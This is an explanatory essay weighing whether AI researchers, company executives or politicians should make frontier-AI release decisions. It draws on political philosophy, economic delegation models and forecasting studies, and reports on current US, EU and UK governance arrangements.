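# AI researchers or politicians: who should make safety decisions about advanced AI

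## What is being decided, and by whom

Safety decisions about advanced AI determine whether, and on what terms, a company may train, release or keep running a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time). The firms that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, currently make most of these decisions. Some people think the researchers who understand the systems best should have more say. Others would give politicians more say, because voters can remove politicians but not researchers.

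In a typical case, a company has trained a model that finds weaknesses in software and writes the code to exploit them, and it has to decide whether to release the model. A hospital could use it to find and fix the holes in its own network, but a criminal gang could use it to get into the same network first.

### The parts of a release decision

People tend to argue about such a release as though it were one yes-or-no question. It has at least five parts:

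- What can the model do? It might break into a well-defended network unaided, or it might only save time for someone who could have done so anyway.
- How likely is harm, given who will have access and how fast defenders can repair their systems?
- How much harm is acceptable in return for the benefits?
- Who bears the harm, and who gets the benefits?
- Who may enforce the answer on those who disagree with it?

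Capability and likelihood are both matters of fact, but people can assess capability far more reliably. Testers can run the model against practice networks and count the break-ins. The likelihood of harm depends on what criminals will try and how many hospitals run old software, so any figure for it is a forecast. Acceptable risk, the level of possible harm a decision-maker will allow in return for a benefit, is a value judgement. Who bears the harm is partly a question of fact, since a break-in would hurt patients who never used the model, and partly a judgement about whether it is fair to expose them to that. Enforcement is a question of authority, which neither test results nor moral views can settle alone.

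Suppose, with invented numbers, that everybody agreed that general release of a model would prevent a thousand small break-ins a year but carry a one-in-a-hundred chance of an attack that shut a country's hospitals for a week. One person would release it and another would not, and neither would be mistaken about what the model would do. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture on nuclear weapons, the political scientist Robert Dahl imagined a choice between two strategies. One offers a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes, nearly the whole US population dies. The other is much less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. Dahl thought a choice like that could have no expert answer.

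He also drew on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a hypothetical epidemic that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the certain 200. When the experimenters reworded the options without changing the outcomes or their probabilities, most people chose the gamble, and sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones. This evidence suggests that technical training does not make people's attitudes to risk more consistent.

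Company leaders sometimes say publicly how much risk they consider acceptable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin (2026), in the opinion piece *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objected that nobody had elected Altman to make that choice, and cited a poll in which 86% of Americans backed independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. The poll asked about standards in general, not how much risk people would accept from a particular model, but it gives some reason to doubt that the public would accept the same level of risk as Altman.

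Sometimes the facts favour one option so strongly that the value judgement hardly matters. *Technocracy and democracy as spheres of justice in public policy* (Gilley, 2016) examines Singapore's decision to allow casinos. The expected gain was about $1.5 billion in 2015, and the country had roughly 27,000 people with gambling addictions. Even if the casinos had caused every case, each addict would have had to cost society $55,000 a year to cancel the gain, and estimates of the real cost ran from about $1,000 to $10,000. The benefits therefore outweighed the harms under almost any weighting of money against addiction. Yet 52% of respondents at a public forum in 2004 opposed the casinos on any grounds, and the calculation leaves out former prime minister Lee Kuan Yew's old objection that a casino would corrupt the city's morals. A similar calculation for a model that helps attackers would be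 much less reliable, because the largest possible harms are rare events with little track record.

### Who holds each decision today

Decision authority is the power to make a choice that binds others. It differs from the standing to advise, which many more people have. In AI, the choices are whether to train a model, deploy it (release it to users), restrict who may use it or for what, or recall it after release, and what thresholds make stronger safeguards compulsory.

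A company needs no government licence to train or deploy a frontier model in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom. Companies also set most of the thresholds at which a model's dangerous capabilities trigger safeguards, and publish them in policies known as safety frameworks. The three jurisdictions differ mainly in what a government can do about a model it objects to.

American federal arrangements are largely voluntary. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes a June 2026 order that lets companies give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finalised its testing framework in August but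 had not made it public when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and audits, which *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, classed as a set of voluntary commitments. The signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of this is a licensing system, but the government has other ways to intervene, and in June 2026 a US order took Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 offline.

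The European Union has the clearest formal powers. Under its AI Act of 2024, a company must notify the European Commission once the computing power used to train a model passes a set amount, and must then assess and reduce the model's risks. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail on these duties. After release, the Commission can request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the Act's timetable, it can also fine companies that do not comply from August 2026.

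The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with the companies, so it can warn a company or a minister about a model but cannot forbid its release. Independent evaluators like the institute, which test models from outside the developer, can generally advise but have no authority to make decisions.

### Researchers, executives, politicians and officials

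"Leave it to the AI experts" can mean several things, because an AI researcher is anyone who does technical work on AI in a university, a company or a government. University researchers can usually speak freely, but they seldom see a model before its release. Company researchers see it first and can run whatever tests they like, but they depend on the company for their salaries and often own shares in it. The executives and the board have the final say, and a board may overrule its researchers for commercial reasons. So a person who opposes government interference because they want researchers to decide may end up leaving the decision to a chief executive.

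Government has a similar division between politicians, who hold elected office, and officials, who are the appointed staff of agencies. Some officials are AI researchers with as much technical training as their counterparts in industry. A politician's ignorance of AI matters less if competent officials do the assessment and the politician listens, but more if the politician can pressure them. In the Associated Press article *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, two former officials said that staff at the US government's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

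### Three claims about knowledge and bias

The case for one decision-maker over another usually rests on some mixture of three claims.

1. AI researchers know better than outsiders what the systems can do.
2. AI researchers give too little weight to harm.
3. Politicians understand the risks less than researchers do.

All three need to be more precise before evidence can test them. A researcher may know what today's model can do but be poor at predicting what next year's will do. Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions and usually no expertise in the subject, are a useful comparison for that second skill. "Too little weight" could mean less weight than the public gives, or less than the researchers' own forecasts would seem to justify. "The risks" range from fraud to catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of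 human control. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that includes human extinction. A politician could understand fraud well and have no grasp of the other risks.

The first two claims can both be true, in which case the people best placed to judge the model would be the wrong people to choose the acceptable risk. An obvious response is delegation, which means giving a decision to someone better informed, with or without limits on what they may choose. Whether to delegate depends partly on how large the knowledge gap and the bias are. It also depends on whether knowledge gives anyone a claim to decide, which political philosophers have argued about since Plato.

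### Whether knowing better gives a right to decide

Philosophers call rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy". *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) lays out the argument for it in four steps: political questions have true answers; only a small elite knows them; if there are true answers, those who know them should rule; therefore the elite should rule.

Dahl's main target was the idea that any elite has all the knowledge it would need to govern. *Democracy and Its Critics* (Dahl, 1989) gives one chapter to this position, which he called "guardianship", and another to his critique of it. In the 1985 lecture, he tested it on nuclear weapons, where the case for expert rule looked about as strong as it could be. Dahl granted that weapons policy needs specialised knowledge that most citizens can't reasonably be expected to have. But it also needs moral judgement, for instance about which targets are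 permissible or how much risk of war deterrence can justify. He saw no reason to think specialists were better at that than other people, and suspected that their work might dull their moral sense.

He also doubted some of their technical judgements, since these often rest on scientifically untested assumptions about how the world works. His example was the American decision to put several independently targeted warheads on each missile. Critics relying on common sense predicted it would backfire. The Soviet Union did the same, arms control became harder, and the Pentagon later suggested both sides return to single warheads.

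Dahl argued against permanent rule by guardians, which hardly anyone proposes for AI. He distinguished it from delegation, in which the public can take the authority back. A legislature is delegating if it leaves release decisions to companies but could change the law next year. Delegation is less reassuring when a decision cannot be reversed. For example, once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy.

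In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) accepted that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which these are, but he denied that this knowledge entitles them to rule. He called the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and his reply to the expert was "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may operate on a patient because the patient consented, but most citizens never consented to be governed by anyone. Estlund proposed instead that a justification for power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, which excludes the crazy and the vicious but includes many people who are simply wrong. Even real expertise fails this test, because reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are.

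A commenter in a 2011 discussion of Estlund on the blog Econlib pointed out that being a non-expert doesn't entitle anyone to power either. Estlund's answer is that if fairness were all that mattered, a coin flip would be as good as an election. He instead compared democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is mistaken, partly because the procedure tends to get things right. A legislature's decision to recall a model could bind the company in the same way, even if the company's researchers were right that the model was safe.

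This is hard to apply to AI companies because Estlund was writing about commands, and a company that releases a product commands nobody. Its defenders can say that it needs no more authority than any other seller. That defense seems right for harm to willing users, but it is much weaker for the hospital patients in the opening case, who bore a risk they had not consented to.

Landa and Pevnick (2019) summarised two standard objections to expert rule: reasonable people disagree about who knows more, and the more knowledgeable group may share a bias that spoils its decisions, even unintentionally. The claim that AI researchers underweight harm is a version of the second objection. *Authority and Expertise* argues that experts are useful to obey only if citizens can identify them more easily than they can judge the issue themselves, and that where citizens have reason to trust different experts,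 no single expert gains authority over all of them. This problem applies to AI researchers, who disagree in public about catastrophic risk.

The other side can make its best reply without claiming that experts should be in charge. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) described three imaginary juries. One ignores the evidence, another decides by conspiracy theory, and the third convicts a man for being a Muslim. Brennan argued that none of their verdicts should stand, even if one happens to be correct. From this he drew a "competence principle": it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through a decision that is incompetent or morally unreasonable. He applied it to voters, politicians and officials as well as juries. The principle can disqualify people from power without establishing who should have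 it, so Brennan does not commit the expert/boss fallacy.

On Brennan's view, a legislator who votes to recall a model knowing nothing about what the tests found has wronged the people affected, whether or not the recall was wise. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks an election settles who should decide. The principle as he worded it covers decisions backed by force, so it does not apply to company boards. But one of his reasons for it, that exposing people to undue risk is unjust, would also apply to a board that released a model without reading the test results.

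Brennan proposed restricting the vote to competent citizens, perhaps by an exam. He admitted that reasonable people could object to any such exam, but he thought the result would still be less unjust than letting everyone vote. His principle applies to each decision as well as to the people who make it, so it also allows a milder remedy. Politicians could still make the decision about a dangerous model, provided they first hear from people who have tested it.

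## Knowledge against bias: a model of when to delegate

Reports from people who have tested a system help a politician only if they are candid, and anyone who wants the system released has a reason to slant them. Economists have studied this problem for decades with a small mathematical model in which one party has the information and another has the authority. The model leaves out almost everything specific to AI, but it shows precisely how much bias a decision-maker should accept in return for better knowledge.

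Suppose a government must decide how widely a company may deploy a new AI system. The best level for the public is t, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 (no release) and 1. Levels above 1 are possible but always excessive. A researcher who has tested the system knows t exactly, while the politician knows only the range. The researcher would like to choose t + b, where b is a fixed bias towards wider deployment. The politician, for now, wants t. The public's loss is the squared distance between the chosen level and t, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

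The economist Bengt Holmström posed the problem this way in a 1980 discussion paper, *On The Theory of Delegation*. For an AI company, the bias b would have to include the executives' commercial interests as well as the researchers' enthusiasm.

### Four ways to decide

A politician who decides alone does best by picking the middle of the range, 1/2. The average squared distance between 1/2 and a random number from 0 to 1 is 1/12, or about 0.083.

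A researcher who decides freely always overshoots by b, so the loss is b². This is smaller than 1/12 when b is below about 0.289, which is also the standard deviation of t, a measure of the politician's uncertainty.

The politician could instead keep the decision and ask for advice. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what happens when the researcher can say anything without penalty and the politician knows about the bias. The researcher can't credibly report t, because if the politician took the number at face value, the researcher would do better to report t + b. But a vaguer message can be credible. In equilibrium, the researcher reveals only which of several intervals t lies in, and the politician picks the middle of that interval.

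Each border between intervals must be a point where the researcher gains nothing by lying. When t falls on a border, t + b must therefore be halfway between the two decisions the politician might take, which makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length w, then N intervals have a total length of Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N intervals fit only if 2N(N−1)b is below 1, and the most informative advice uses the largest N that fits. The probability that t falls in an interval of length L is L, and the average loss there is L²/12. Adding up L³/12 over all the intervals gives an expected loss of 1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3.

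With b = 0.1, for example, at most two intervals fit. They run from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1, and the politician responds with 0.15 or 0.65. A researcher who finds that t is 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses.

The remaining option is to let the researcher choose up to a ceiling, which is best set at 1−b. The researcher hits the ceiling whenever t is above 1−2b. Values of t from there up to 1 average exactly 1−b, so the ceiling is the politician's best guess for the cases it affects. When t is below 1−2b, the loss is b² as before. The cases above that point contribute 2b³/3, and the total is b² − 4b³/3 for b up to 1/2. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that no other binding rule does better under these assumptions, even one that uses lotteries. Once b reaches 1/2, the politician should fix the level at 1/2 and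 ignore the researcher.

| Who decides | Expected loss | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politician alone | 1/12 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Politician, on the researcher's advice | 1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3 | 0.031 (N = 2) | 0.083 (N = 1) |
| Researcher, freely | b² | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Researcher, under a ceiling of 1−b | b² − 4b³/3 | 0.009 | 0.054 |

When b is 0.1, the public loses about a third as much from handing over the decision as from taking advice, and adding the ceiling helps little. When b is 0.3, a researcher without the ceiling does slightly worse than a politician who knows nothing about the system, and the public benefits from the researcher's knowledge only if there is a ceiling.

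### Why advice can become worthless

To see why advice fails at b = 0.3, suppose the researcher promises to say "low" when t is below 0.2 and "high" otherwise. A politician who believed this would respond with 0.1 or 0.6. The researcher wants t + 0.3, which is closer to 0.6 whenever t is above 0.05, so they would say "high" in nearly every case. A politician who worked this out would respond to "low" with 0.025 and to "high" with 0.525. Now even a researcher who finds that t is 0 prefers "high", because they want 0.3, which is closer to 0.525 than to 0.025. The researcher therefore always says "high", and the politician learns nothing about t. The same thing happens wherever the researcher puts the border, for any b of 1/4 or more.

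This argument assumes that the researcher sends a single message straight to the politician. Goltsman and colleagues showed that a neutral mediator who deliberately garbles some messages can get more information from the researcher, because exaggeration no longer has a predictable effect. The loss is then b(1−b)/3, which is 0.070 at b = 0.3. Several rounds of conversation can also convey some information at that level of bias, but neither method does as well as the ceiling.

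### How a less informed person can set a useful limit

A politician who doesn't know t can improve on the choice of a researcher who does, because setting the ceiling requires knowing only b and the range of t. With b = 0.3, a free researcher will sometimes choose levels as high as 1.3, and the politician can tell without any test that anything above 1 is too high. Forbidding only those levels cuts the loss from 0.090 to 0.072, which is already lower than the loss from the politician's own guess. Lowering the ceiling further, to 0.7, increases the loss somewhat when t is close to 1 but reduces it by more when t is in the middle.

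The politician also has to keep to the bargain. If a researcher with a bias of 0.3 chooses 0.6, the politician can infer that t is 0.3 and will be tempted to cut the level. A researcher who expects this will choose a higher level, and the politician again has to interpret the researcher's choice as advice. This may partly explain why *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the person who delegates worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. On this reasoning, a limit announced before the tests would be better than an open-ended power to overrule the company afterwards.

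Dessein's main result is that delegating to a better-informed person is better than asking for their advice, as long as the conflict is not too large relative to the uncertainty. In the example here, this holds whenever advice conveys anything, because N is then at least 2 and the second term of the advice formula is at least b², which is the whole loss from free delegation. The result can fail in longer chains of command. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias. For some degrees of disagreement, the senior official's filtering makes advice better than delegation.

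Whether a ceiling is also the best rule beyond this example depends on the distribution of t. According to *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011), Holmström found that the politician need only forbid decisions above a limit. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) studied a much wider class of cases and found that an unbroken range of permitted decisions is best when the two parties' preferences are close enough. Otherwise, forbidding some decisions in the middle can be better.

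Suppose, as in an example from *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026), that the bias is 0.1 and the politician knows that t is either 0.4 or 0.9. Permitting only those two levels gives the right answer every time, which no ceiling can do. The researcher wants 0.5 or 1.0, and in each case the nearest permitted level is the correct one. For an AI system, the two levels might be release to a few vetted testers and general release, with nothing in between.

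If the politician has no idea how likely each value of t is and wants to limit the damage in the worst case, a fixed ceiling stops helping. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that the best fixed rule is then free choice for b up to 1/2 and no choice above that. The best rule overall draws the limits at random, which is hard to imagine a government doing with AI releases. A government that has dealt with few comparable systems may be closer to having no idea of the distribution than to knowing it, so the table probably overstates how much a ceiling helps.

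### Changing the assumptions

Elections and donors can bias politicians too, so suppose the politician aims at t + d rather than t. If the politician decides alone, this adds d² to the public's loss, and at b = 0.3 a d of only 0.09, in either direction, makes the politician a worse choice than a free researcher. When the politician takes advice, the loss also depends on the gap between b and d, because people are more candid with someone whose goals are close to their own. With b = 0.3, a politician who leans towards deployment by 0.1 can get a meaningful "low" or "high" from the researcher, and the public's loss falls to 0.071, including d². A politician who leans towards caution by the same amount learns nothing, and the loss is 0.093. So the public can be better off with a politician who shares a little of the researcher's bias than with an unbiased one.

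Politicians might also keep decisions they should delegate. Dessein and Holden (2021) modelled organisations in which people enjoy decision-making for its own sake, and found that uninformed superiors may fail to delegate, especially at the top.

Independent tests help the politician by shrinking the knowledge gap. If an outside evaluator can establish which half of the range t lies in, the politician's loss from deciding alone drops to 1/48, or about 0.021. That is well below every loss in the table for b = 0.3, but still twice the loss from a free researcher with b = 0.1. For the politician to match that researcher, the evaluator would have to narrow t down to about a third of the range.

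Tests also limit the false claims a researcher can make without being caught. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from verifiable claims, which people can withhold but cannot falsify. A capability result is verifiable if an evaluator can rerun the test, while a forecast of harm is much closer to cheap talk.

So far the researcher has known t from the start, but real researchers choose what to investigate. Deimen and Szalay (2017) found that an expert who makes the decision learns what is best for themselves and acts on it. In some situations, an expert who can only advise instead gathers information equally useful to both sides, and advice then works better than delegation. This seems to me the most serious challenge to Dessein's result in the case of AI, because a company free to release a system has more reason to study whether customers will like it than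 whether it could harm strangers.

Squared loss also treats too much deployment and too little as equally bad. This is hard to defend when only one of the errors can be reversed. A company can widen a restricted release later, but it cannot recall published weights. Suppose overshooting does nine times as much harm as undershooting by the same amount. A politician deciding alone would then choose 1/4 instead of 1/2, and would do better than a free researcher whenever b is above about 0.144, half the earlier threshold. The best ceiling falls from 1−b to 1−3b, so a researcher with b = 0.1 could go up to 0.7 rather than 0.9. If overshooting is a hundred times as harmful, the best ceiling leaves that researcher no discretion.

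The bias b could come from a mistaken belief as well as from a divergent interest. One researcher might want the share price to rise, while another wants exactly what the public wants but underestimates the danger. Both would choose t + b, and both might exaggerate if they expect a politician to discount their advice. But evidence can change the second researcher's mind, and that researcher has no motive to avoid looking for it. Unusual beliefs can even be useful. In *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), the best person to delegate to is someone less sure of the right answer than the decision-maker is, because that person thinks more of the options are worth investigating.

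Finally, the calculations assume that everybody knows b, but much of the disagreement about AI is over its size. A company may insist that its b is zero, while its critics think it is enormous. A ceiling still works fairly well if the politician misjudges b. If b is really 0.3 and the politician sets the ceiling for 0.1, the loss is 0.063 instead of 0.054. If b is really 0.1 and the politician sets the ceiling for 0.3, the loss is 0.015 instead of 0.009, which is more than the loss with no ceiling but only half the loss from relying on advice.

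Doubt about b also affects which advice a politician should believe. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a version of the model, by Morgan and Stocken, in which the adviser may or may not be biased. An unbiased adviser can report low values of t precisely and be believed, but not high values, because a biased adviser would also want to report those. A researcher who tells a politician that a system should be released to almost no one is therefore easier to believe than one who says it is ready for everyone.

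## How well AI researchers predict what AI can do

In the calculations above, the researcher knew exactly how widely a system should be deployed. Real researchers know less, especially about models that nobody has built yet. Their forecasts about such models are fairly easy to check, because several groups of experts have written down their predictions and some of the deadlines have passed.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

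The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

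By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of these were about AI: three on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and one on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

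| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four, and they gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But the experts still put it at only 8.6%, so in 2022 both groups would have told a government that it probably did not need to prepare for that level of mathematical ability by 2025.

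Expertise made less difference over all 38 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored at about the tournament's 3rd percentile. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, so a politician would have gained much more from combining many forecasts than from choosing the most accurate group.

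The experts' lead on AI may also come partly from optimism about technology in general. On clean energy, experts again predicted more progress than superforecasters, but this time they were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with $4.50 from the superforecasters and an actual cost of $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with 0.32 million from the superforecasters and an actual figure of 0.01 million. Four AI questions are too few to show whether the AI experts knew something outsiders didn't or were optimistic at a time when optimism happened to be right.

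The tournament also asked about threats to humanity over the rest of the century. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. A researcher's good record of predicting benchmark results therefore gives little reason to trust their estimate of the chance of extinction.

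### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

The institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), along with superforecasters and members of the public. The panel's experts include policy researchers and economists as well as AI scientists and industry leaders, so the median expert is not quite the same as the median AI researcher.

One LEAP question used the "time horizon" measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, participants predicted the longest horizon any model would reach at 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public,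 according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median and within 18 minutes of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. If the 80% horizon just kept that pace, it would pass six hours by the end of December, and all three medians would be much too low.

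The post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* is one forecaster's account of a similar mistake in predicting the horizon at 50% reliability. The longest horizon measured at the time was about five hours, and the older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster predicted 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster than the trend, but decided within about a month that this was too low.

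LEAP's experts also underestimated progress in programming. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* took this as a sign that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. The jump looks less dramatic in light of a footnote, which explains that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while four leading models had previously solved one each, covering three different problems in total.

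Superforecasters seem to have caught up with the experts since 2022, at least on some questions. By spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability in 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the public. When participants forecast AI's overall impact on society a second time, after nine months, superforecasters raised their answers about twice as much as experts did. Perhaps careful outsiders can now see what the experts knew in 2022. But in the late-2025 survey, the experts still tended to predict more progress when the two groups disagreed.

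LEAP's forecasts of harm will take much longer to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public said 35%. In the same survey, experts gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The US government issued the order against Claude Fable 5 two days after the survey closed, but the order didn't restrict an initial release because the model was already public.

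### Misjudging a tool while using it

Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low, but people can overestimate how much AI helps with real work. The best evidence for this is a randomised trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). The trial recruited 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For most tasks, a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI tools, usually a code editor running Anthropic's models of the time. Because the programmers defined the tasks first, AI couldn't look productive merely by generating more code.

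The programmers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%. When they had finished, they believed it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The researchers had also asked 54 machine-learning experts, some of them from frontier AI companies, and 34 economists for predictions, and offered them money for accuracy. The machine-learning experts expected AI to cut working time by 38%, and the economists expected 39%. Technical knowledge of AI gave no advantage here. Both groups were further off than the programmers, who knew the projects.

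The programmers misjudged the average effect of the tool, but the times they predicted correlated fairly well with the times they took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). AI also didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to help most. Screen recordings showed that AI reduced the share of time they spent writing code and looking things up, but they instead spent time writing instructions, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

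Some of this was specific to the setting. The projects were old and averaged over a million lines of code, and the programmers already knew them so well that an assistant had little to add. Becker and colleagues warned that people starting a new project, or working on unfamiliar code, might well save time. The trial is still a reason to be careful with claims about dangerous capabilities. A model that does well against practice networks may be less useful to a criminal attacking a real hospital, and security staff who have tried the model could be wrong about how much it helped them.

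METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include no effect.

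The true gain was probably larger than this, because the programmers most enthusiastic about AI had become the hardest to test. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and more programmers were refusing to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Becker and colleagues concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but that their data were only very weak evidence of how much.

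A later pilot, described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided this problem by letting everyone use AI. Participants received either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 at random and had eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This is good evidence of progress from one model to the next, but it can't show how either compares with working without AI.

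### The certainty trough

These studies measure whether people were right, but the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how sure they were. In *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 history of nuclear missile guidance, he argued that the people who produced the accuracy figures were relatively uncertain about them, because they knew how much judgement had gone into the tests. The most confident people were a step further from the work. They were committed to the missile programme and relied on the figures, but hadn't produced them. Uncertainty was high again among people further away, who distrusted the programme or preferred a rival technology. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the curve dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough.

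In AI, the people in the trough would be executives, investors and sympathetic officials, who rely on test results but didn't run the tests. If the pattern holds, a chief executive will give a politician a more confident account than the company's researchers would. The same could happen within a government, where a finding could lose some of its caveats each time it is passed on, from the testers to their managers and then to a minister.

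O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) mention this pattern in the introduction to their survey of AI researchers, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, and infer that people should be sceptical of anyone who assesses a technology while having a political or financial stake in it. Becker and colleagues' trial loosely fits the pattern, since the machine-learning experts were one step removed from the programmers' work and expected larger gains than the programmers did. But the trough concerns confidence, and neither confidence nor doubt is a good guide to whether someone is right.

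### What company staff can see

Staff at AI companies also have information that even excellent outside forecasters lack. They can see unreleased models, how much computing power went into them and how colleagues use them.

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and access to its staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the figure was 1.9 times.

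The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that some of the evidence came from three internal models that had finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. He also noted that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, although people inside the companies had been warning of one. If METR's estimate is right, well-informed outsiders gave the insiders' claims too little weight.

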